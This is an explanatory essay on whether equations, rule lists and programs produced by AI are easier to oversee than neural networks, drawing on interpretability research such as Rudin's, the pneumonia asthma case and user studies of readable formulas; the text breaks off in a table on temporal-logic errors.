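# Are AI systems that output equations and programs easier to oversee than neural networks?

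## What is a symbolic model, and what does it mean to oversee one?

A symbolic model is written in a notation with defined rules. It can be an equation, a decision tree, a rule list, a computer program or a formal proof. People have written such models by hand for centuries, and machines have produced some of them since the 1950s, when a program called the Logic Theorist proved mathematical theorems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins its history of machine discovery in science with the DENDRAL project at Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s. The project's Meta-DENDRAL program used examples to learn rules for interpreting chemical measurements. Another early system, BACON, recovered forms of well-known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios and products in tables of numbers.

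Most of the AI that people use today consists of neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. A very large set of learned numbers, the weights, determines what output a given input produces. A neural predictor is a network whose answers people use directly. Reading its weights gives a person almost no idea of how it will behave, which is a problem for whoever is responsible for it. People could instead have the AI produce a readable equation or short program and use that for answers, but it isn't obvious that this makes oversight easier.

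### Four kinds of output

Equations come from symbolic regression, the automatic search for a formula that fits data when nobody has fixed the form of the formula in advance. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, ran such a search on lithium-ion battery measurements and got one line for the number of charging cycles a cell will last:

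log₁₀(cycles) = 3.208 + 9.535x + 4.475|x + 0.0411|

Here x is the lowest point of the shift in the cell's discharge curve between cycle 10 and cycle 100, usually a small negative number. Anyone with a calculator can work out that an x of −0.02 gives a predicted lifetime of about 1,290 cycles and an x of −0.10 gives about 330. On 40 test cells, the equation accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of lifetime.

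A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of every branch. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which the rules are checked in order and the first one that fits a case gives the prediction. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) explains the format with an example close to this typical rule: "If age is over 70 and the patient has chest pain, predict high risk; otherwise go to the next rule."

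Program synthesis means automatically producing a program from examples, tests, a description or a formal statement of requirements. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri gives a program that labels the behaviour of two laboratory mice. It labels the behaviour a sniff if the mice are close together or if their accelerations are nearly equal. The program was right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for a neural network on the same task.

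A formal proof is a chain of reasoning in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. In the proof language Lean, this line proves that the order of addition does not matter for whole numbers:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The claim comes before the `:=` sign and the proof comes after it. Here the proof cites a fact already in Lean's library. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a proof as a certificate that a verifier accepts. A proof doesn't make predictions. AI systems now write proofs far longer than this one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where three AI systems worked in sequence. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well, found a geometric construction. A second system proved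 it correct, and a third translated the proof into Lean.

### A network is a formula too

It is tempting to say that symbolic models are formulas and networks are something else. That is wrong. Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, compare Coulomb's law for the force between two charges, F = kq₁q₂/r², with a network trained on the same measurements. The network is a formula as well, a nest of weighted sums:

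F = σ(ΣW σ(ΣW σ(… ΣWx)))

Each W stands for learned weights, x for the inputs, and σ for a fixed nonlinear function applied at each layer. Both formulas would fit in a file, and neither has secret parts.

Symbolic models and neural networks differ in size, structure and whether their parts have names. Coulomb's law has one constant, and a reader can see from the r² in the denominator that doubling the distance quarters the force. Even a toy network with the same three inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units has 321 adjustable numbers. Distance enters through 64 of them, and its effect on the output also depends on the other numbers.

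An equation can also be too large to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a model to predict loan defaults and got a product of 42 features, each raised to its own fitted power. Every term is visible, but hardly anyone could use the equation to explain a refusal to an applicant. The team then cut it to a rule over seven features, of the form "predict default when these are high and those are low". Across four financial datasets, they found that dropping weak features reduced accuracy very little, but that a simple rule could still classify cases usefully without ranking them as the original equation did. So "symbolic" and "readable" are separate properties. A readable model is short and plain enough for a trained person to follow step by step, though it may still be wrong.

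### How a search arrives at a formula

A formula for the stopping distance of a car is small enough to carry through the whole process:

d = v + v²/14

A car travelling at v metres per second needs d = v + v²/14 metres to stop. A physics student can derive this formula by assuming that the driver takes one second to react, during which the car covers v metres, and that the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which takes another v²/(2 × 7) metres. But suppose that a symbolic regression program, rather than a person, produced the formula from a few thousand recorded emergency stops.

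Someone first had to choose a language, which is the set of pieces a formula may contain. Makke and Chawla give a small library as an example: addition, subtraction, multiplication, and the numbers 1 and −1. These pieces can form every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and only those. The stopping formula needs division, so a search limited to this library could not have found it with any amount of data.

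The search then proposes candidate formulas. PySR, a common search tool, keeps populations of formulas, mutates and recombines them, and fits their constants, as *DeSyR* (2026) explains. A language model can also influence the search, even though the resulting equation contains no neural network. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes equation templates as Python functions and a numerical routine fills in the constants. Xie and colleagues got their best overall results by giving the language model a narrower role. It chose the variables, operators and search depth, while PySR generated the formulas and a fixed set of numerical tests determined which ones to keep.

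A score ranks the candidates. *DeepPySR* (2026) gives the usual form,

cost = loss + β × (number of nodes)

where the loss measures the misfit to the data, the nodes are the symbols in the formula, and β sets the price of each. Written out as v + (v × v)/14, the stopping formula has seven nodes. A term for wet roads would add several more, so it would pay its way only by reducing the loss by more than β for each of them. Scores for trees work similarly: Babbar and colleagues add a penalty for branching to the share of cases the tree gets wrong. For programs, an evaluator usually runs the candidate and returns a number.

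In the last step, someone chooses among the formulas PySR returns, which range from short and rough to long and accurate. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) chose its published equations from 25 independent runs, weighing accuracy against complexity and preferring the simpler formula when two fitted about equally well. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (Gaba, 2026) lists several other selection rules.

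| Step | In the stopping example | What the finished formula reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Speed, numbers, +, ×, ÷ | The pieces it contains, but not the ones that were missing |
| Search | Thousands of candidates, bred from one another | Nothing |
| Score | Misfit to the recorded stops, plus a price per symbol | Nothing |
| Selection | One formula out of the range | Nothing |
| Artifact | d = v + v²/14 | Everything |

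Researchers can publish the hidden rows, as the physicists did, but a person who sees only the equation cannot recover them. Even the last row can be incomplete. Lumadjeng and colleagues point out that earlier work on the type of equation they study showed readers a shortened version but reported the performance of the full one.

### Four oversight tasks

Oversight is a bundle of jobs, and a model can make one of them easy and leave another as hard as before.

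Predicting the output is the simplest task. At 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, the formula gives 14 + 14 = 28 metres. At twice the speed it gives 28 + 56 = 84 metres. A neural predictor would produce these figures just as quickly, but a reader who has the formula can also see that the braking part grows with the square of the speed, and she knows what the formula will give at speeds nobody has tried.

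To spot an error, she needs something to compare the formula with, and the units help. A speed is not a distance, so the first term must include a hidden factor of one second, which is the driver's assumed thinking time. The road safety charity Brake asked the Transport Research Laboratory to check a similar figure, and Brake's *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* reports an average of 1.5 seconds. The 14 corresponds to a friction coefficient of about 0.7, which is fair in dry weather, but friction can drop to 0.4 in the wet, according to Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*. At 28 metres per second, that drop increases the braking distance from 56 metres to 100. This second error is harder to notice because the formula has no symbol for rain, so the reader has to realise that something is missing. It has no symbol for hills either, unlike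 the version for road designers in TxDOT's *4.11.1 Stopping Sight Distance*.

The main strength of short formulas is that their errors are easy to trace and repair. Chalkdust, a mathematics magazine, analysed the rule behind the distances in Britain's Highway Code and traced most of the shortfall to a thinking time of 0.68 seconds, apparently chosen because it made the sums easy in feet and miles per hour. Correcting the thinking time in the metric formula means writing 1.5v in place of v, which raises the answer at 28 metres per second from 84 to 98 metres and leaves the braking term unchanged. A neural predictor has no single parameter for reaction time, so engineers would normally train it further on better data and then retest it in full, since the new weights may change answers that used to be right. Still, a fault that is easy to find can go uncorrected for a long time. The AA's *Drivers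 overestimate stopping distances* (2026) notes that the Highway Code's typical stopping distances have not changed since the 1960s.

The remaining task is to prove that a property holds for all inputs, which no finite number of tests can do. For the stopping formula, one line of calculus is enough. The slope is 1 + v/7, which is positive at every speed from zero upwards, so a faster car never gets a shorter distance. The range matters because at a speed of −7, for a car in reverse, the formula returns −3.5 metres. The guarantee also covers only the formula, and a driver who is looking at a phone will travel further than the formula predicts. Proving a property of a large program requires a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do, and a machine to check the proof.

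### Programs that call networks

Many systems are hybrids, in which a readable program calls neural modules for tasks that are hard to write as plain rules. Suppose a car travelling at speed v is programmed to brake when the gap ahead is smaller than v + v²/14, and a neural network estimates that gap from camera images. A reader can understand the rule without knowing which images will make the car brake. If the network estimates the gap at 90 metres when it is 40, the car may fail to brake even though the formula is correct.

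Guarantees are still sometimes possible. Chaudhuri describes a method for proving that the rest of the program keeps the system safe whatever the network returns. The braking instruction fails this test, because a network that always reported a gap of a kilometre would keep the brakes off. A program that limits a network's speed requests to 14 metres per second passes, at least for the speed limit. The guarantee depends on how much the readable part controls without relying on the network's answer.

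### Three senses of transparency

Much of the confusion over whether a model is "transparent" arises because the word has several meanings. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three. Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and work through the whole model in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the learning procedure works and can, for instance, prove that it will converge to a single solution.

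The stopping formula is simulatable, and it is decomposable for a reader who knows that the 14 is twice a deceleration. The loan equation with 42 features is not simulatable, even if each exponent has a clear meaning. Lipton argues on the same grounds that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warns against trusting the apparent meaning of a part. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

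Many symbolic models do badly on algorithmic transparency. An evolutionary search relies on chance and can return a different equation on the next run, which is one reason to run it 25 times. The problem comes from the search method rather than from the use of symbols. Babbar and colleagues' algorithm searches its whole space of small trees and returns every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. It skips only the parts of the space that it can prove contain no such tree. A reader of one of the returned trees therefore knows that the search missed no tree with a better score.

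Such exact searches are feasible only for small languages, so usually a person can simulate the result but nobody could follow the process that produced it. Is a readable result enough for oversight when the process that chose it is opaque?

In pure mathematics, checking the final result is often enough. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had a language model write about a million programs in search of large sets of points with no three in a line. The best program in eight dimensions built a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The researchers could check this set directly, without reading the failed programs, and then simplify the code by hand into an explicit construction. Georgiev and colleagues likewise hold that mathematicians can still study the object AlphaEvolve finds, even if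 its more complicated search process becomes hard to interpret.

Someone reading a formula fitted to recorded emergency stops can calculate with it, repair it and prove theorems about it. But they can't tell from the formula whether all the recordings came from dry roads, or whether another formula with a term for rain narrowly ranked second because it was four symbols longer.

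## Why do many researchers prefer models that people can read?

Many researchers would choose the stopping formula over a network that predicts slightly better, even though the formula can leave out rain without anyone noticing. The best-known defence of that choice is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin was addressing people who use machine learning to help decide who gets bail, credit or medical treatment. Many of them relied on black boxes and then added software to explain the decisions. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a company's trade secret. She argued that they should build readable models instead.

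### Why not explain the black box?

In this field, an explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that if the simpler model gave the same answer as the black box for every input, nobody would need the black box. As long as people do need it, the two must give different answers for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box in one case out of ten, and readers can't tell which cases those are.

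Even a model that closely matches another system's answers can mislead people about how that system works. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores computed from the other two.

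This logic works for explanations that imitate a whole model, but some explanations describe only part of a model's behavior. "Doubling the speed more than doubles the stopping distance" is true of the stopping formula at every speed above zero, but it can't replace the formula. A statement about a network can likewise be true but incomplete. Rudin responds that incomplete explanations often omit what matters. She gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

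A readable model needs no second model to explain it. Rudin's example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. A judge can see from the rules that they don't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long forms are also more likely to contain clerical errors. If typists get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

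Based on the documentation for COMPAS, Rudin thinks the model may not be complicated and that people could read it if the company published it. Some models are opaque because companies choose to keep them secret, and advances in machine learning won't change that.

### Many good models for the same data

Readable models wouldn't help much if they predicted badly. Rudin called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income). Her later work tries to explain why.

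The explanation builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four conflicting accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains all the near-best models within some class, like the small trees that Babbar and colleagues' algorithm returns.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that readable models can predict about as accurately as a neural network on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. An eight-layer neural network predicted defaults correctly 72.2% of the time. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored 72.3%, and a readable additive model scored 73.8%, all give or take about two points. A single tree with seven leaves scored about 72%. The models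 relied on different columns to different degrees. Scrambling one column, an outside estimate of risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. FICO had supplied the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, whose organisers had assumed that no readable model could compete with them.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) makes the argument geometrically. It treats each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If k non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, which is the set of good models, each ball contains a simple model, so at least k of the good models are simple.

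Large Rashomon sets (many models that perform about equally well) tend to come from noisy data, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's score on the training data a poor guide to its performance on new cases, especially for complicated models, because they fit chance patterns in the sample. Practitioners therefore switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those are about equally good.

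The argument depends mainly on the assumption about δ. The assumption is plausible for loan records, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. But no short list of rules closely approximates a network that recognises a chair from pixels, so the argument does not apply to problems like that. Even when a simple model exists, finding the best small tree is computationally hard in general, although a modern algorithm found the seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds.

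*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) notes that Breiman meant the Rashomon effect as a warning against drawing conclusions from a simple model that fits well. If a dozen models fit equally well, the fit gives no reason to believe any one of them describes how the world works. Both uses of the idea seem right to me, but only for different purposes. A bank that needs a workable rule can use any good one, but a scientist looking for a mechanism can't tell from the fit which model describes it, and has the same problem when choosing among equally good equations.

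### How much accuracy does readability cost?

For tables, the best recent evidence comes from a public leaderboard. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, sifted 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rate methods on the Elo scale that chess players use, where a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. One of the entrants is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which draws a separate curve for each column, sometimes adds a few terms for pairs of columns, and sums the results. A reader can inspect every curve. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a competing model, reproduces the standings as of October 2026:

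| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 18% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 65% of datasets, a modest advantage, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance that can make predictions for a new table without further tuning.

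Neural networks now fill the top places on a benchmark whose curators excluded data generated by deterministic functions. These results count against the strong version of Rudin's claim. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) wrote that huge networks had not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

However, a higher-ranked model may be only slightly more accurate. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares a foundation model with a modified version that shows how much weight each known case carries in a prediction. Across 55 classification datasets, the original was right 83.33% of the time and the modified version 82.87%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The modified version still uses a network to judge which cases are alike, so nobody could work through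 it by hand. The table's last column suggests a larger gap for the EBM. For a measure like an error rate, a 21% cut would mean going from 10% to about 8%. Whether that improvement justifies using an unreadable model depends on how serious the errors are.

Earlier findings are also mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models performed better by a limited margin, and another on public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. The choice of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression led at predicting numbers, but no stable ranking emerged for predicting categories. The study compared readable methods only with one another,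 so it doesn't show how much performance, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one.

All these benchmarks use fixed tables, so they can't measure what Rudin thinks is the main benefit of reading a model, which is that it helps people improve the data. Her team once predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Power engineers read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. This is one researcher's account of her own project.

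For images and language, Rudin accepts in a 2025 essay that very complex networks perform best. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, but she doesn't measure how large the networks' advantage is. A short list of rules about individual pixels would make little sense, so researchers have tried to make the networks themselves easier to interpret. One design compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known examples. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues report that such networks were as accurate as unconstrained ones. Users can see which parts the network matched, but what counts as a match still depends on a learned measure of similarity.

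Hybrids of this general kind are common. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combined deep learning with rules, programs or other symbols, and classed 45% of them as hybrid designs.

### Two faults that good scores hid

Rich Caruana and colleagues' 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. But another program had learned readable rules from the same records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

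A model that people could read had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew this was because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* explains that a hospital using the model for triage might treat these patients less aggressively, which would remove the reason for their low risk. The researchers decided against using a neural network built for the same task because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

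Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with the kind of additive model that EBMs now implement. The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a single visible term. They proposed either deleting the term or letting medical experts redraw it.

Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have found this fault. Those patients had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicted lower risk for people with asthma would have scored better. A tester could have found the fault by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and checking whether the predicted risk fell. This test also works on neural networks, but someone has to suspect asthma before running it, whereas the people who read the rules had no such suspicion until they saw the rule. They did need to know how hospitals treat asthma, or they might have accepted the rule as a discovery.

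The second case comes from Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. For their 2024 paper *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues built game-playing agents that choose their moves from named quantities, such as the positions of objects and the distances between them. An agent that played Pong well based its moves on the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the two heights nearly always match.

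The team removed the opponent's paddle from the information available to the agent, which then had to learn to track the ball. Again, the ordinary score could not reveal the problem, because the shortcut worked against the only opponent the agent ever played. Hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour would have exposed the shortcut immediately, in a conventional network as well. That test takes almost no effort, but people had trained agents on Pong for years without seeing a reason to run it.

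### Editing a model and contesting its decisions

Both repairs depended on a part that people could find and change. Rudin and colleagues describe software that makes this easier. GAM Changer lets a doctor or other expert reshape the curves of an additive model. TimberTrek displays a Rashomon set, such as the 1,365 best small trees for one set of arrest data. A user who dislikes one tree can look for another that is about as accurate. A user who requires that predicted risk never fall as the number of past offences rises can, without retraining, discard every tree that breaks this rule.

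An edit can go wrong even when everyone can see it. If the pneumonia team deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, a related column such as wheezing could take over part of the effect. Redrawing the asthma term by hand doesn't change the other terms, but it will probably lower the model's score on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. The editor then has to trust medical knowledge over the test score.

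The person affected by a decision usually can't change the model, but being able to read it can help him contest the decision. Under the three-rule list, a defendant can count his prior offences and show that the court has the wrong number, or argue that his age should not count against him. With COMPAS, he can check his answers on the form but not what the program does with them. A formula that a company keeps secret is no easier to contest than a network, so the model has to be published as well as readable.

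Publishing a rule has a drawback, because people who can read it can game it. FICO builds credit models with logistic regression, partly because it is interpretable. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. Rudin replies that a system people can game this way is probably badly designed, and that borrowers should have to become better credit risks to raise their scores. This standard is fair, but few scores fully meet it.

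She also suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule looks more useful on the current evidence for tabular data, because the accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models varies widely across datasets.

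### The case against interpretability as a goal

Lipton's three senses of transparency already complicate the claim that readable models are "more interpretable". He also argues that if trusting a model means expecting it to perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust whether or not people can read it. He warns that requiring transparency could rule out any system that exceeds human ability at a complex task. Doctors might feel more comfortable with a simple model that led to worse outcomes for their patients.

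In her 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" and "opaque" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can establish that a given technical feature, such as a small number of rules, makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and can often get that without interpreting the algorithm. For example, an auditor can check whether a lender's model makes more mistakes about one group than another by comparing the error rates. Krishnan thinks that treating opacity as the problem makes interpretability the goal, when it is only one possible solution, and discourages people from looking for others.

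Rudin concedes much of the first argument. She holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible and that each field must decide which constraints make a model useful to its members. Particular claims can still be precise without a general definition. Anyone can check whether "this tree has seven leaves" or "predicted risk never falls as age rises" is true of a model. Experiments still have to settle whether such properties help people do their jobs.

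The argument about ends and means is harder to answer. Krishnan is right that measuring outcomes is often a more direct way to check for discrimination than reading a model, and a reader of the three-rule list could not work out its error rates for different groups without data. The best reply is that auditors have to know what to test for, as they do when they compare groups. Nobody at the hospitals was asking whether asthma looked protective, nor was anyone playing Pong asking about the opponent's paddle. In both cases, people found the question by reading the model, and a simple test could then have confirmed the answer.

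Two successes are weak evidence that readable models have a general advantage, though. Both were reported because a reader noticed something odd, and a fault that every reader missed would go unreported. Studies in which people examine models could show how often readers miss faults, but Stan and colleagues found few such studies in the literature they reviewed.

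## Do people who can read a model catch its mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who can read a model catch its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The team registered its hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable comparison afterwards.

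The shorter of the two formulas was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula gives a price of $840,000 for a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. Anyone looking for a weakness in the formula can see that each extra bathroom adds $350,000, whether or not the apartment has room for one.

### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

In the first experiment, the team recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The team built the eight-fact model to give the same rounded predictions as the two-fact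 model for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how it looked on the screen.

People first practised on ten apartments and learned what each had really sold for. Then, for each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average results for ten ordinary apartments:

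| What people had | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible formula, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Visible formula, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Hidden formula, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden formula, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
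| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

A visible formula helped people predict the model's output only if it was short. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind those who saw no formula and relied on their memory of the practice round. Even with the short formula, the average guess was off by $132,000. A pocket calculator would have given the model's prediction to within rounding, so most people were probably estimating rather than calculating.

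The formula did not make people follow the model's advice more closely either. Following it would have reduced their errors, because the two-feature model's average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000, well below any group's.

The last two apartments were unusual. The first was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the short formula valued it at $1.19 million. People with a model priced this apartment less accurately than people with no model, and those who could see a formula did worse than those who couldn't. The researchers invented the second apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both formulas valued it at about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula stayed closer to that figure than people whose formula was hidden, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

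To check whether New York's prices had confused people, the team repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided all the prices by ten. As before, the short formula helped people predict the model's prices, and seeing a formula made them less likely to correct the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment.

### Why did seeing the formula hurt?

In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, the disadvantage disappeared. This time people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. The team measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

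weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who adopts the model's figure scores 1, and one who settles halfway between their own figure and the model's scores 0.5. The group averages all lay between 0.55 and 0.64. Showing people the short formula had no reliable effect for ordinary apartments, and this time those who saw it corrected the model's figures for unusual apartments about as much as the other participants did.

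The team had two possible explanations for the change. One was information overload, in which a formula on the screen might distract people from the apartment's details, whereas people who had already priced the apartment had probably noticed the bathrooms. The other was anchoring, because people in the first two experiments could still see their guess at the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. People with the short formula guessed the prediction more accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, their guesses were higher and could have pulled their final estimates up.

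The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and showed half of them a message that flagged the odd apartments as possible outliers. The model still valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million. Without the message, people who could see the formula estimated $1.43 million on average, and people who couldn't estimated $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

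Anchoring on a guess can't explain this result, because nobody made a guess. The result fits the overload explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people find a price more convincing when they can follow the arithmetic behind it. A warning would weaken that conviction, just as it would redirect attention under the overload explanation. If overload were the only cause, eight coefficients should also have interfered with error correction more than two did, but the earlier experiments found no strong effect of that kind. The long formula did make people worse at predicting the model's prices and slightly worse at pricing ordinary apartments, so overload probably plays some part. The team didn't record where people looked or what they were thinking, so the experiments can't settle the question.

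The difference between the groups was also small compared with the error they all left uncorrected. The formula would have priced the same apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the formula took off about $70,000, those who couldn't took off about $180,000, and even the people who saw the warning took off only about $230,000.

### Data scientists and planted faults

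The apartment study tested people who used a model on one case at a time. The pneumonia researchers instead reviewed a whole model before anyone relied on it, and found the asthma rule. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how well data scientists do this kind of review. Rich Caruana worked on both the pneumonia models and this study.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received a table of 1994 American census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an EBM, an additive model with a readable curve for each column. The other five had boosted trees and a tool called SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the columns. The researchers had altered the data to reproduce problems that practitioners often meet. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the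 average age in the table, as happens when someone fills in missing entries with the average. This made the model's predictions spike at 38.

The researchers asked questions that pointed towards six such problems, and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six. Four of the eleven noticed something wrong with age. Only one noticed that the table listed the same employer under three names, "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt". Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

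One participant with a readable model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The spike, like the asthma rule, was plainly visible and made little sense, but most of these readers passed over it or found a reason for it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw genuine charts, while others saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared to matter most. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Few people in any group voiced suspicion, and about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

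The survey also found that people using the additive model answered more factual questions about their charts correctly than people using SHAP, thought the work was less taxing, and had less confidence in the model when the labels were scrambled. These results support Rudin's view that a readable model is better than an explained black box, but the survey also shows that practitioners can trust both too much.

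### Reading rules about time

Prices and incomes are familiar to most people. The notation that engineers use to specify how a robot or a circuit should behave is not. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a small language for such rules. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". A rule for a car might be

G(obstacle → brake)

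which means that at every moment, if there is an obstacle, the car brakes. Without the G, the rule covers only the first moment of the journey, and the car may ignore every obstacle after that.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to turn English sentences into LTL and found that the most common error was leaving out an "always". They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it. The team then tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

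| | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when translating LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
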